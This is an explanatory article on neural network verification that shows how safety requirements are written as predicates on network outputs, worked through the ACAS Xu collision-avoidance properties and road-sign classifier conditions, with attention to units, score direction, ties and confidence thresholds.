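# Safety specifications as predicates on neural network outputs

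## What it means to state safety as a condition on outputs

A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers tuned by training, while ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers use neural networks in robots, aircraft and medical devices, where a wrong output can hurt someone, so they need a way to state what the network must never do. One way is to write a condition on its output, such as that the dose stays between two limits or that the chosen action is not "turn right", and to specify the set of inputs for which the condition must hold. Engineers can then determine mathematically whether the network meets the condition on all of those inputs. Computer scientists call this work neural network verification.

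The condition is usually much weaker than "the network is correct". Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls a full proof of correctness unrealistic for tasks such as recognising cats, because nobody can define the task mathematically. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a network. People can often write down a narrower requirement. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a network steers a robot and must not choose "right" when there is an obstacle to the robot's right. A robot that never leaves its corner also meets this requirement, so meeting it does not show that the network steers well.

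### The network as a function

After training, the network's parameters are fixed, so it is a mathematical function f that takes a vector of n numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or joint angles, and returns a vector of m numbers. The network computes this function in layers, each of which multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies an activation function to the result. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit that computes one entry of a layer's output vector is called a neuron, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

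The meaning of the m output numbers depends on the task. A regressor outputs a quantity, such as a price, a steering angle or the position of a robot's hand in metres. A classifier outputs one number, called a score, for each label in a fixed list, and its answer is normally the label with the highest score.

Many classifiers end with the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and −1 become roughly 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Softmax preserves the order of the labels because the exponential function is increasing and all the labels share one denominator, so a condition about which label ranks highest can refer to the scores directly. To turn "the network answers *stop*" into a condition on numbers, the writer also has to know how the classifier picks a label from its outputs. Bollig's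 classifiers resolve a tie in favour of the label with the lowest number, and a classifier for two labels may have a single output and a threshold.

### Predicate, safe set, unsafe set

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, give a definition that covers regressors and classifiers alike. Take an input set X, and let the output set Y contain every output that the network produces on it:

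Y = { f(x) : x in X }

A safety specification S is a predicate over the output, which means a condition that is true or false of each output vector. The network is safe if and only if

Y ∩ ¬S = ∅

where ¬S stands for the output vectors that violate S. In words, nothing the network produces on X violates the condition.

The formula treats S as a condition and as a set at the same time, and this does no harm. Given an output predicate, collect all the vectors for which it is true, and the result is the safe set. Everything else is the unsafe set, or forbidden output region. Given either set, "y lies in the safe set" is a predicate again. The same claim therefore has three wordings:

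- S(f(x)) is true for every x in X.
- The output set lies inside the safe set.
- The output set and the unsafe set have no point in common.

If the first wording is false, some x in X has an output that violates S. That output belongs to Y and lies outside the safe set, so the second and third wordings are also false. Conversely, if either of those is false, so is the first. An input in X whose output violates S is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim.

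A specification can describe either the safe outputs or the unsafe ones, whichever is more convenient, but converting between the two requires negating the condition correctly. If a regressor's output y must stay between 0 and 5, the safety predicate is "y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 5", and the unsafe set is "y < 0 or y > 5". The "and" becomes an "or", and the inequalities become strict because 0 and 5 are safe.

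A safety requirement on outputs depends on which inputs it covers. Requiring that a network not choose *right* makes sense when a robot has an obstacle to its right, but not when the robot is in an empty hall. An input set together with an output predicate is called a property, and a program that tries to prove a property or find a counterexample is called a verifier. Shrinking the input set or enlarging the safe set makes a property easier to satisfy, and every network satisfies a property whose input set is empty. "Safe" in this technical sense therefore means safe with respect to a particular input set X and safe set S, and a reader needs to know both to interpret a claim that a network has been proved safe.

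The definition is also narrow because S depends only on the output. The requirement that y equal the larger of two inputs is not an output predicate, because it refers to the inputs. Albarghouthi's specification language is broader and allows conditions that relate outputs to inputs, or one run of a network to another.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

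y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

It computes max(x1, x2), the larger of its inputs. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) uses two identities that explain why. The first is max(s, t) = t + ReLU(s − t), where the ReLU term adds s − t if s is larger and zero otherwise. The second is t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), which lets a number t pass through a layer of ReLU neurons as the pair ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t). Combining the identities with s = x1 and t = x2 gives the formula above. Bollig presents the same network in matrix form. The rows of the hidden layer's weight matrix are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the output weights are (1, 1, −1), and every bias is zero.

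Let both inputs range over the interval from 0 to 1, so that the input set is a square, and consider two properties.

The first specification has the output predicate y ≤ 1.5. It holds because y is the larger of the two inputs, and neither input exceeds 1. In terms of sets, the output set is exactly the interval from 0 to 1, which doesn't overlap the unsafe set of values above 1.5.

The second has the predicate y ≤ 0.9. It fails, and the input (1, 0) is a counterexample because ReLU(1 − 0) is 1 and the other two terms are 0, so the output is 1. The output set and the unsafe set overlap on the interval (0.9, 1].

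Changing the input set can reverse either result. The second property would hold if the inputs stopped at 0.9, and the first would fail if they ran up to 2, for instance at (2, 0).

### Why test runs cannot prove the first claim

Now suppose someone can run the network but does not know that it computes a maximum. Running it on random inputs is a good way to test the claim y ≤ 0.9, because a single counterexample disproves it. The counterexamples are the points in the square where at least one input exceeds 0.9. They cover 19 percent of the area, so ten random runs will find at least one with a probability of about 88 percent.

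The claim y ≤ 1.5 is different. Every run returns a number no greater than 1, which is encouraging, but each run covers one point and the square contains infinitely many. To see that the gap matters, add three more neurons to the network, so that its output gains the term

100·ReLU(x1 − 0.54) − 200·ReLU(x1 − 0.55) + 100·ReLU(x1 − 0.56)

This term is zero except when x1 lies between 0.54 and 0.56, where it rises to a peak of 1 at x1 = 0.55. The two networks give identical results on all 121 combinations of the input values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, but at (0.55, 1) the enlarged network outputs 2. The first claim is true of one network and false of the other, so the 121 results do not determine whether it is true. A finer grid would have the same problem, because a narrower peak could fit between its points.

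Testing every input is possible in principle, because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, but it takes too long in practice. The standard 32-bit format has a little over a billion values between 0 and 1, so a network with two inputs in that range has about 10^18 possible input pairs. Testing them all at a billion runs per second would take some 36 years. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs, so testing every possible image would take far longer.

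Finitely many runs can support a proof when an argument shows that they are enough. Bollig gives a second network of the same shape as the first, with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it behaves roughly like a maximum, but its exact function is hard to see from the weights. Its three output weights are positive, and a sum of ReLU terms with positive weights is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The largest value of a convex function over a square occurs at a corner. Four runs give 0.07, 1.148, 1.067 and 1.062 at the corners, so y ≤ 1.5 holds for this network too. The network with the hidden peak has an output weight of −200, so the argument doesn't apply to it, and trained networks generally have weights of both signs. For them, a verifier needs another way to reason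 about the whole input set at once.

### Where the form comes from

Conditions of this kind were applied to programs before they were applied to neural networks. *How can we reason about software* (Leroy, 2021) traces the proof of programs to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. Hoare's notation places a precondition before a program and a postcondition after it, meaning that if the precondition is true at the start, the postcondition is true at the end. Albarghouthi writes properties of networks in the same style. The input set serves as the precondition, and the output predicate is a simple kind of postcondition.

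Researchers were applying the idea to small networks by the 1990s. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994), Thrun proved rules of the form "if the input lies in this box, the class is C". His method added the negation of the conclusion to the constraints and showed that no input could satisfy them all. Under one rule, a table-mounted robot arm was in a safe position whenever two of its joint angles stayed below certain limits. That rule alone covered 17.1 percent of the arm's possible configurations. In *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (2009), De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder searched a given input space for a network's optimal output, with guaranteed bounds on the result.

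Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* appeared a year later. Subsequent work usually treats it as the starting point, and a 2018 survey, *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, calls it seminal. The paper defines a network as safe if its output stays within fixed bounds for every possible input. Pulina and Tacchella believed theirs was the first formal verification of a functional machine learning technique, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Thrun's proofs. They tested their method on a regression network with three hidden neurons that predicted the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from six joint angles. All 141 training examples had positions within 0.35 metres of the centre, and the typical error on held-out examples was 0.024 metres, which they considered very satisfactory. Nevertheless,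 their verifier found inputs that drove the output beyond 0.55 metres. The tightest bound they could prove was 0.575 metres, about 64 percent wider than the 0.35 they wanted.

A blog post on the paper, decomposition.al's *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), describes the property as a little dull, since a line of code after the network could clamp the output to the permitted range. If the range condition is the only requirement, clamping is enough and is often good engineering, but it does not make the prediction accurate. At one of the inputs that Pulina and Tacchella examined, the true position was 0.17 metres and the network's output was 0.484. Clamping would return 0.35, which is inside the range but still more than twice the true value.

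The post also raised the questions of what safety could mean for a classifier and whether the method would ever scale to networks of useful size. The following year, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reported results on 45 networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network output one of a few advisories to the aircraft and had 300 ReLU neurons, while earlier dedicated tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden ones. Katz and colleagues proved several properties, including that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course.

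## From a written requirement to a formula: the aircraft collision avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues checked networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. The system tracks another aircraft, called the intruder, and advises its own aircraft, the ownship, whether to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that raised concerns for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that replaced the table take up less than 3 megabytes. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues call ACAS Xu the oldest benchmark in the field. Verifiers were still competing on it that year, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).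 ACAS Xu makes a good worked example because every input has a physical meaning and each requirement fits in a sentence.

Seven quantities describe an encounter. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds) determine which of the 45 networks runs. Network 2,3, for instance, runs when the previous advisory is "weak left" and the time is 5 seconds. The other five quantities are the network's inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft.

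Each network outputs five scores, one per advisory. Clear of conflict (COC) means the aircraft can carry on. Weak left (WL) and weak right (WR) are turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left (SL) and strong right (SR) are turns of 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the highest. In the formulas below, each abbreviation stands for that advisory's score.

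Each property in this section concerns a single run of the system. In flight, the system runs repeatedly, and its advice can change which network runs next. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) addresses this problem.

### Translating property 3

Property 3 covers an intruder that is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. The hazard is that the system advises the aircraft to carry on. The writer's first decision is which outputs carry that hazard. The COC score alone is not enough, because a COC score of 20 makes "carry on" the advice if the other scores are all 30, but not if WL is 15. The condition therefore has to compare COC with the other four scores:

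COC > WL or COC > WR or COC > SL or COC > SR

A shorter way to write this is COC > min(WL, WR, SL, SR). In the unsafe set, COC is less than or equal to every other score. The condition allows any of the four turns.

A network's outputs are an unlabelled list of numbers, so whoever writes the specification also has to know which position belongs to which advisory. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that passes specifications to several verifiers, lists strong left before weak right. The CAISAR code for the same networks uses the order COC, WL, WR, SL, SR, as Katz and colleagues do. Anyone who numbered the outputs from the tutorial's list would swap strong left and weak right. This wouldn't affect property 3, which treats all four turns alike, but a property meant for strong left would apply to weak right instead.

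Katz and colleagues give only lower limits for the heading and the two speeds, so the table's upper limits for these inputs come from the full input ranges listed in MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*. Both angles are measured counterclockwise from the ownship's heading.

| Input | Full range | Range in property 3 | Offset | Scale | Property 3 after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.30353 to −0.29855 |
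| Angle to intruder | −π to π rad | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | 0 | 2π | −0.00955 to 0.00955 |
| Intruder's relative heading | −π to π rad | 3.10 to π rad | 0 | 2π | 0.49338 to 0.5 |
| Ownship's speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 650 | 1,100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 600 | 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The last three columns are needed because two versions of the networks are in use. One takes inputs in feet, radians and feet per second. The other, which the verification competition uses, takes each input with an offset subtracted and the result divided by a scale. The lower distance limit, for example, becomes (1500 − 19791.091) / 60261 ≈ −0.30353. The output condition needs no conversion here because all five scores share one offset and one positive scale, so scaling does not change their order.

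The last step is to put the formula back into words, using only what it contains. It covers encounters in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. The intruder's heading is within about 2.4 degrees of the opposite of the ownship's, and both aircraft fly at more than 650 miles per hour. In every such encounter, at least one turn must score lower than COC.

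This is narrower than "directly ahead and moving towards the ownship". At those speeds the aircraft close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second, and the condition does not cover slower head-on encounters. The heading range is also one-sided. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder that deviates slightly from head-on in the other direction has a heading just above −π, which the condition "at least 3.10" excludes. Covering both sides would require a second range, from −π to −3.10. People who know the hazard would have to judge whether these omissions matter, but the omissions are easier to notice in the sentence than in a list of scaled decimals.

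### The ten properties

Cordeiro and colleagues count nine properties and say they came from the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software. The appendix by Katz and colleagues lists ten and states the output conditions in words. The formulas below treat a tie as a violation.

| No. | Requirement | Output predicate | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, the COC score stays within a fixed limit. | COC ≤ 1500 | All 45 | Proved on 41, unfinished on 4 |
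| 2 | In the same situation, COC never has the highest score. | COC < max(WL, WR, SL, SR) | 36 (previous advisory not COC) | Proved on 1, failed on 35 |
| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is not COC. | COC > min(WL, WR, SL, SR) | 42 (all but 1,7 to 1,9) | Proved on 42 |
| 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead and moving away, but slower than the ownship, the advice is not COC. | COC > min(WL, WR, SL, SR) | 42 (all but 1,7 to 1,9) | Proved on 42 |
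| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is strong right. | SR < min(COC, WL, WR, SL) | 1,1 | Proved |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is COC. | COC < min(WL, WR, SL, SR) | 1,1 | Proved |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn. | min(SL, SR) > min(COC, WL, WR) | 1,9 | Unfinished |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advice was weak left, the advice is COC or weak left. | min(COC, WL) < min(WR, SL, SR) | 2,9 | Failed |
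| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advice is strong left even after weak right. | SL < min(COC, WL, WR, SR) | 3,3 | Proved |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advice is COC. | COC < min(WL, WR, SL, SR) | 4,5 | Proved |

Properties 6 and 10 share an output predicate but have different input sets and networks. Properties 3 and 4 also share one and apply to the same 42 networks, so they differ only in their input sets. Input sets are easy to miscopy. For property 4, Katz and colleagues set the intruder's speed at 700 to 800 feet per second. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists 0 to 400 under the same property number, and a proof for one range does not cover the other.

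Property 5 demands more of the network than property 3 does, because it prescribes one advisory instead of ruling one out. Its input set places the intruder 250 to 400 feet away, at an angle of 0.2 to 0.4 radians. Its heading is within 0.005 radians of opposite, and neither aircraft is flying faster than 400 feet per second. Strong right has to beat every alternative, so the predicate joins four inequalities with "and":

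SR < COC and SR < WL and SR < WR and SR < SL

An output is unsafe if any of the four conditions fails. Angles are measured counterclockwise, so positive angles lie to the left. A writer who assumed clockwise angles would mistakenly require a strong right turn when the intruder is on the right.

### Property 1 and the scaled threshold

Property 1 applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the ownship is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder is flying at 60 feet per second or less. After scaling, the distance becomes exactly 0.6 and the two speeds become 0.45 and −0.45. Whoever chose these limits probably picked round numbers in scaled units and then converted them to physical units.

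The output limit of 1500 is in unscaled units, so for the competition's version of the networks it needs converting too. MathWorks gives the output offset and scale as 7.52 and 373.95, and CAISAR gives them to more digits:

(1500 − 7.518884) / 373.94992 ≈ 3.99113

CAISAR's tutorial file has the same limit, 3.9911256459. A property that omits the conversion looks right but tests almost nothing, because a scaled score of 1500 corresponds to an unscaled score of about 561,000. The predicate would therefore allow a COC score hundreds of times larger than intended.

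Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between physical quantities and the numbers a network uses the embedding gap. One remedy is to write the specification in physical units and have software convert it, as in the specification language Vehicle, but the conversion constants must still be right. Vehicle's tutorial divides the ownship's speed by 1,200, where MathWorks and CAISAR both use 1,100. With the competition's networks, a check meant for speeds of 980 to 1,200 feet per second would therefore cover about 953 to 1,154, leaving out the fastest aircraft. Comments in the same tutorial label the distance in metres, although the numbers are in feet. A requirement about an intruder 1,500 metres away, entered as 1500, would reach the network as 1,500 feet, or 457 metres.

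Even with correct units, property 1 does not determine which advice the system gives. If COC scores 1,400 and every turn scores 20, the property holds although COC is the worst option. If COC scores 1,600 and every turn scores 2,000, the property fails although the system sensibly advises carrying on. A specification meant to constrain the choice of advice should compare scores, as property 3 does.

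A limit on the score itself makes sense when the score is used for more than choosing an advisory. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) explains that the networks learn to reproduce the table's scores, and not only the best action, because the scores also feed a Kalman filter, which handles noisy measurements. An abnormally large score could matter there even when it doesn't change the advisory.

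### Property 2 and the direction of the scores

Property 2 has the same input set as property 1 and requires that COC not have the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five options. This requirement is weak, because COC can rank fourth out of five and still satisfy it.

People used to ordinary classifiers easily reverse property 2. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes it as requiring that COC not be the optimal action, and calls the output unsafe when the COC score is the lowest. The lowest score wins in these networks, so that version forbids "carry on" when a very slow intruder is more than ten miles away, even though "carry on" is the natural advice in that situation.

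Some related networks and modified copies add to the confusion because their advice is the option with the highest score, not the lowest. The HorizontalCAS networks tested in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* use this convention. MathWorks multiplies the last layer of the ACAS Xu networks by −1 so that its standard classification functions work. For those flipped networks, property 1 becomes COC ≥ −1500, and property 2 does forbid COC from having the lowest score, but COC can still be the advice.

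A simple precaution is to run the network on an encounter with an obvious answer before writing the formula. MathWorks does this with a distant intruder, and the network returns clear of conflict (COC). If the writer reads a different advisory from the scores, they have probably mistaken whether the lowest or highest score is best, the order of the outputs, or the units.

### Ties

"COC is not the lowest score" is ambiguous when COC and strong left tie for lowest, and published versions of property 3 differ on that case. *SpecRepair* (2021) requires COC to be strictly greater than the smallest other score, so a tie is a violation. Vehicle counts a score as lowest only if it is strictly below all the others, so in a tie no score is lowest and the property holds. The CAISAR tutorial allows a tie in its explanatory text but treats it as a violation in its code.

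When advisories tie, the aircraft's action depends on how the surrounding software breaks the tie. If the software takes the first advisory in the list, it selects COC in every tie that includes COC, so a tie in property 3 leads to the hazard the property should exclude. Treating ties as violations is safe under any tie-breaking rule.

The same caution means that property 5 must require the score for strong right to be strictly below every other score. CAISAR's code instead defines "lowest" once, with ≤, and uses that definition for all the properties. A tie therefore counts against the network in property 3, where the definition is negated, but in its favour in property 5. Strong right is last in the list, so software that picks the first of the tied advisories would give different advice from what property 5 seemed to guarantee.

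Exact ties are rare, so the two readings will seldom lead to different verdicts. But a reader can't tell from "minimal" which one the writer meant, and specifying it in the formula takes only one symbol.

### What the checks found

Across the ten properties, Katz and colleagues checked 171 combinations of a property and a network. They proved that the property held in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on 5. The proofs for property 1 took about four and a half days of computing in total, and the single proof of property 6 took 50 hours. Property 7, whose check did not finish, covers the networks' full range of distances, angles and speeds.

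The counterexamples to properties 2 and 8 were handled differently. For property 8, the network's advice disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour was judged acceptable and not in need of repair. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may advise another even when the intruder is far away.

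That explanation is only partly convincing. A tendency to repeat a turn explains why COC is not the best option, but property 2 fails only when COC is the worst. MathWorks also ran the property on the nine networks whose previous advisory was COC, which the 2017 check had left out, and found counterexamples on five of them, even though those networks had no earlier turn to repeat. The violations are also not always isolated points. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that they make up at least 2.35 percent of the input set for network 2,7.

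The exact number of failures is also in doubt. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* gives 34 networks instead of 35. MathWorks likewise found 34 failures among the 36 networks from 2017, but its check was inconclusive for networks 3,3 and 4,2. Several verifiers report that the property holds on network 4,2, according to VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*. Rounding could explain a difference of one, since Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic, which they acknowledged did not guarantee soundness.

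Later tools have closed some of the gaps. MathWorks proved property 1 on all 45 networks, including the four that had timed out. Checks have also become faster. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports a limit of 116 seconds per check, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that many checks took between 1 and 30 seconds.

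The competition runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including those that Katz and colleagues had excluded. In MathWorks' run on the same full set, property 3 fails only on networks 1,7, 1,8 and 1,9, which Katz and colleagues left out in 2017. These networks apply when the previous advisory was COC and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation. The failures do not contradict the 42 proofs, which cover the other networks. They also do not necessarily reveal a fault, because an intruder straight ahead but at a different altitude may not call for a turn. Whether property 3 holds therefore depends on which networks are tested.

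## Writing the condition for a classifier

Because most classifiers choose the label with the highest score, their inequalities point the opposite way from those of the aircraft networks, but the conditions have the same structure. Label c wins if its score y_c exceeds every other score:

y_c > y_j for every label j other than c

Each inequality holds on one side of the flat boundary where the two scores are equal. The outputs on that side form a half-space. With m labels there are m − 1 inequalities, and c has the highest score exactly where all m − 1 half-spaces overlap. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score leaves the output in the same region.

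### Five conditions for a road-sign classifier

Suppose a car's classifier has four labels: stop, yield, and speed limits of 80 and 120 kilometres per hour. STOP, YIELD, L80 and L120 stand for their scores, and the input set contains images of stop signs. The table lists five conditions that an engineer might place on the output. A tie counts as a violation in all of them.

| Requirement | Output predicate | When it fits |
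|---|---|---|
| "Stop" is required | STOP > max(YIELD, L80, L120) | Every other answer is dangerous |
| "120" is forbidden | L120 < max(STOP, YIELD, L80) | One particular answer is dangerous |
| "Stop" or "yield" is required | max(STOP, YIELD) > max(L80, L120) | Several answers lead to acceptable behaviour |
| "Stop" is in the top two | STOP exceeds at least two of the other three scores | A person or another program chooses from a shortlist |
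| "Stop" leads by a margin δ > 0 | STOP ≥ max(YIELD, L80, L120) + δ | Rounding or later changes to the network could reverse a narrow win |

If the scores are STOP 2.5, YIELD 3, L80 1 and L120 0, the network predicts "yield". These scores violate the required-label and margin conditions but satisfy the other three. Three of the five forms appeared among the aircraft properties, where property 5 requires a label, property 3 forbids one and property 8 allows either of two.

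The top-two condition is short in English but longer as a formula:

(STOP > YIELD and STOP > L80) or (STOP > YIELD and STOP > L120) or (STOP > L80 and STOP > L120)

This form grows quickly with the number of labels. To be among the top five of 43 labels, a label must rank above some set of 38 of the other 42, and there are 111,930 such sets.

Conditions that use only "and", such as a required label or a margin, have convex safe sets, meaning that every point on the line between two safe outputs is also safe. An "or" can make the safe set non-convex. List the scores in the order STOP, YIELD, L80, L120. The outputs (5, 0, 0, 4) and (0, 5, 0, 4) give "stop" and "yield", so both are safe when "120" is forbidden. The point halfway between them, (2.5, 2.5, 0, 4), is unsafe because "120" has the highest score. If the network can produce both safe outputs, a verifier that encloses all the network's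 outputs in one convex shape has to include the halfway point, even if the network never produces it. The verifier then cannot prove the condition unless it divides the input set into smaller parts.

### Forbidding one dangerous confusion

A network that always outputs "stop" never outputs "120", so requiring one label is at least as strict as forbidding any other. A network that outputs "yield" satisfies the weaker condition but fails the stronger one. If the hazard is a car accelerating into a junction, forbidding "120" may be enough for safety, because a car whose network outputs "yield" at a stop sign will probably still slow down.

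Leino and Fredrikson (2021) argue in *Relaxing Local Robustness* that some mistakes are understandable even when an attacker causes them, such as taking a leopard for a jaguar. Some images also contain two subjects, so either label could be right. Requiring a single label in such cases would reject acceptable behaviour. Relaxing this requirement can also have a practical benefit. For a version of the aircraft task, they trained networks that can certify in a single run that small input changes will not produce particular wrong advisories. Earlier formal methods took hours to prove this, even on smaller networks.

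An intermediate option is the single inequality STOP > L120. It guarantees that "120" does not get the highest score, but it also rejects outputs where "yield" scores highest and "120" scores higher than "stop". The safe set is one half-space, which is easy to check.

A forbidden-label condition rules out only the misclassification it specifies. Forbidding "120" for a stop sign still allows "80", which may be nearly as bad. The writer therefore has to decide which labels are dangerous for each kind of sign. Reading a stop sign as "120" could cause a collision at a junction. Reading a 120 sign as "stop" could cause hard braking on a motorway, and ruling out that error requires a separate property with its own input set.

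### Confidence thresholds

Engineers often want a margin in terms of probability, for example that the network give "stop" a probability of at least 0.9. People commonly call the softmax probability of a label the network's confidence in it. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(y_c) gives

p_c = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(y_j − y_c))

where the sum runs over every label j other than c. The probability is at least 0.9 exactly when the denominator is at most 10/9, which means that

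Σ exp(y_j − y_c) ≤ 1/9

With two labels, the sum has one term, so taking logarithms turns the condition into the linear inequality y_c − y_j ≥ ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

With more labels the boundary of the safe set is curved, and many verifiers accept only linear inequalities. A simple remedy is to divide the allowance of 1/9 equally among the rivals. With ten labels there are nine rivals, so each term may be at most 1/81, and c needs a lead of ln 81, or about 4.39, over each of them. For m labels and a threshold p, the sufficient lead is

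ln((m − 1) · p / (1 − p))

At p = 0.9 this comes to 3.30 for four labels, 5.93 for 43 and 9.10 for 1,000.

The linear condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose c leads one rival by 3 and the other eight by 20. The probability of c is about 0.95, yet the condition fails because 3 is less than 4.39. If c leads all nine rivals by only 3, its probability is about 0.69. Proving the linear condition proves that c meets the 0.9 threshold, but a counterexample to the condition may still meet the threshold. Its actual probability should be computed before calling the network unsafe.

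A low threshold can also fail to guarantee the right answer. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) point out that the threshold on the right label's probability must be above 0.5 to guarantee that the network chooses that label. If the probabilities are 0.40 for "stop", 0.45 for "yield", 0.10 for "80" and 0.05 for "120", the output meets a threshold of 0.4 for "stop", but the network answers "yield". With a threshold of 0.5 or lower, the specification needs a required-label condition as well.

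### Abstaining

Some systems act on a classifier's answer only when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise hand over to a person or a backup. If handing over is safe, the specification can allow it. With a threshold of 0.9, the condition for a stop sign becomes that every label other than "stop sign" has a confidence below 0.9.

A linear version of this condition has to err in the opposite direction from the one above. A label can reach 0.9 only if it leads every rival by at least ln 9. It is therefore enough to show that each wrong label j has some rival i for which

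y_j < y_i + ln 9

*Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks* (Afzal, Akshay and Gupta, 2025) uses this approximation and works out its error. With ten labels, a wrong label might lead each of its nine rivals by exactly ln 9. The sum of exponentials is then 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the confidence is only 50 percent. A reported counterexample may therefore be a case where the system would have abstained.

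Abstention can also be an extra label. Leino and Fredrikson add a "reject" score to their networks, which is highest whenever the answer is not guaranteed to stay acceptable under small changes to the input. The safety condition then allows either "stop" or "reject".

A network that always abstains satisfies these conditions, so engineers also need to measure how often a given network abstains on ordinary inputs. They must also decide what the system should do when the network abstains, since a car approaching a junction still has to do something without an answer from its classifier.

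Abstention protects against wrong answers only if the network's confidence is low when it is wrong, and softmax does not ensure this. Multiplying scores of 2, 1 and −1 by 10 raises the top label's probability from about 0.705 to about 0.99995. A network whose last layer multiplied the scores by 10 for every input would make the same mistakes with much greater confidence.

Afzal and colleagues found confident errors in networks that read German road signs. In 45 cases, they searched for small changes to an image that would alter the network's label. They found such changes in 42 cases and ran out of time on the other three. The results were the same when they counted only wrong answers above a confidence threshold, at every threshold they tried up to 98 percent. One network read an 80 sign as "120" with 99.99 percent confidence after each pixel value had changed by at most 5 on a scale of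 0 to 255. Before relying on a threshold, engineers should check how often answers above it are right on labelled data, and also test it on altered inputs.

### Local robustness

The road-sign cases are examples of local robustness, the property that small changes to one given input do not change the label. In the terms used so far, it combines a required-label condition with an input set centred on one input x0. A common choice of input set lets each of the n input numbers vary by at most ε:

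|x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε for every i from 1 to n

The output predicate is y_c > y_j for every other label j. *SpecRepair* instead writes it as y_c = max_j y_j, which also accepts ties. The input set is called a ball of radius ε, although under the L∞ distance it is a box.

Researchers often write local robustness as F(x) = F(x0), where F returns the winning label. Because x0 is fixed, we can compute F(x0) once and write it into the specification as a constant. The condition is then an ordinary predicate on the network's output for x, rather than a comparison between two runs.

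That constant can be either the network's label for x0 or the true label, and the choice matters when the network is wrong. If the network classifies a particular stop sign as "120" and does the same throughout the ball, it is locally robust with respect to its own label, but x0 itself is a counterexample when the true label is used. Casadio and colleagues prefer the network's label during training, so that engineers can control robustness and accuracy separately. The true label is better for a safety claim about a known sign, because a consistently wrong answer is still dangerous.

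The road-sign benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, combines three networks, three images for each and five values of ε (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15) to give the 45 cases. Two of the networks classify more than 95 percent of the German test images correctly, and the third about 82 percent. The benchmark yielded 42 counterexamples and no proofs, so accuracy on unaltered images is weak evidence of robustness.

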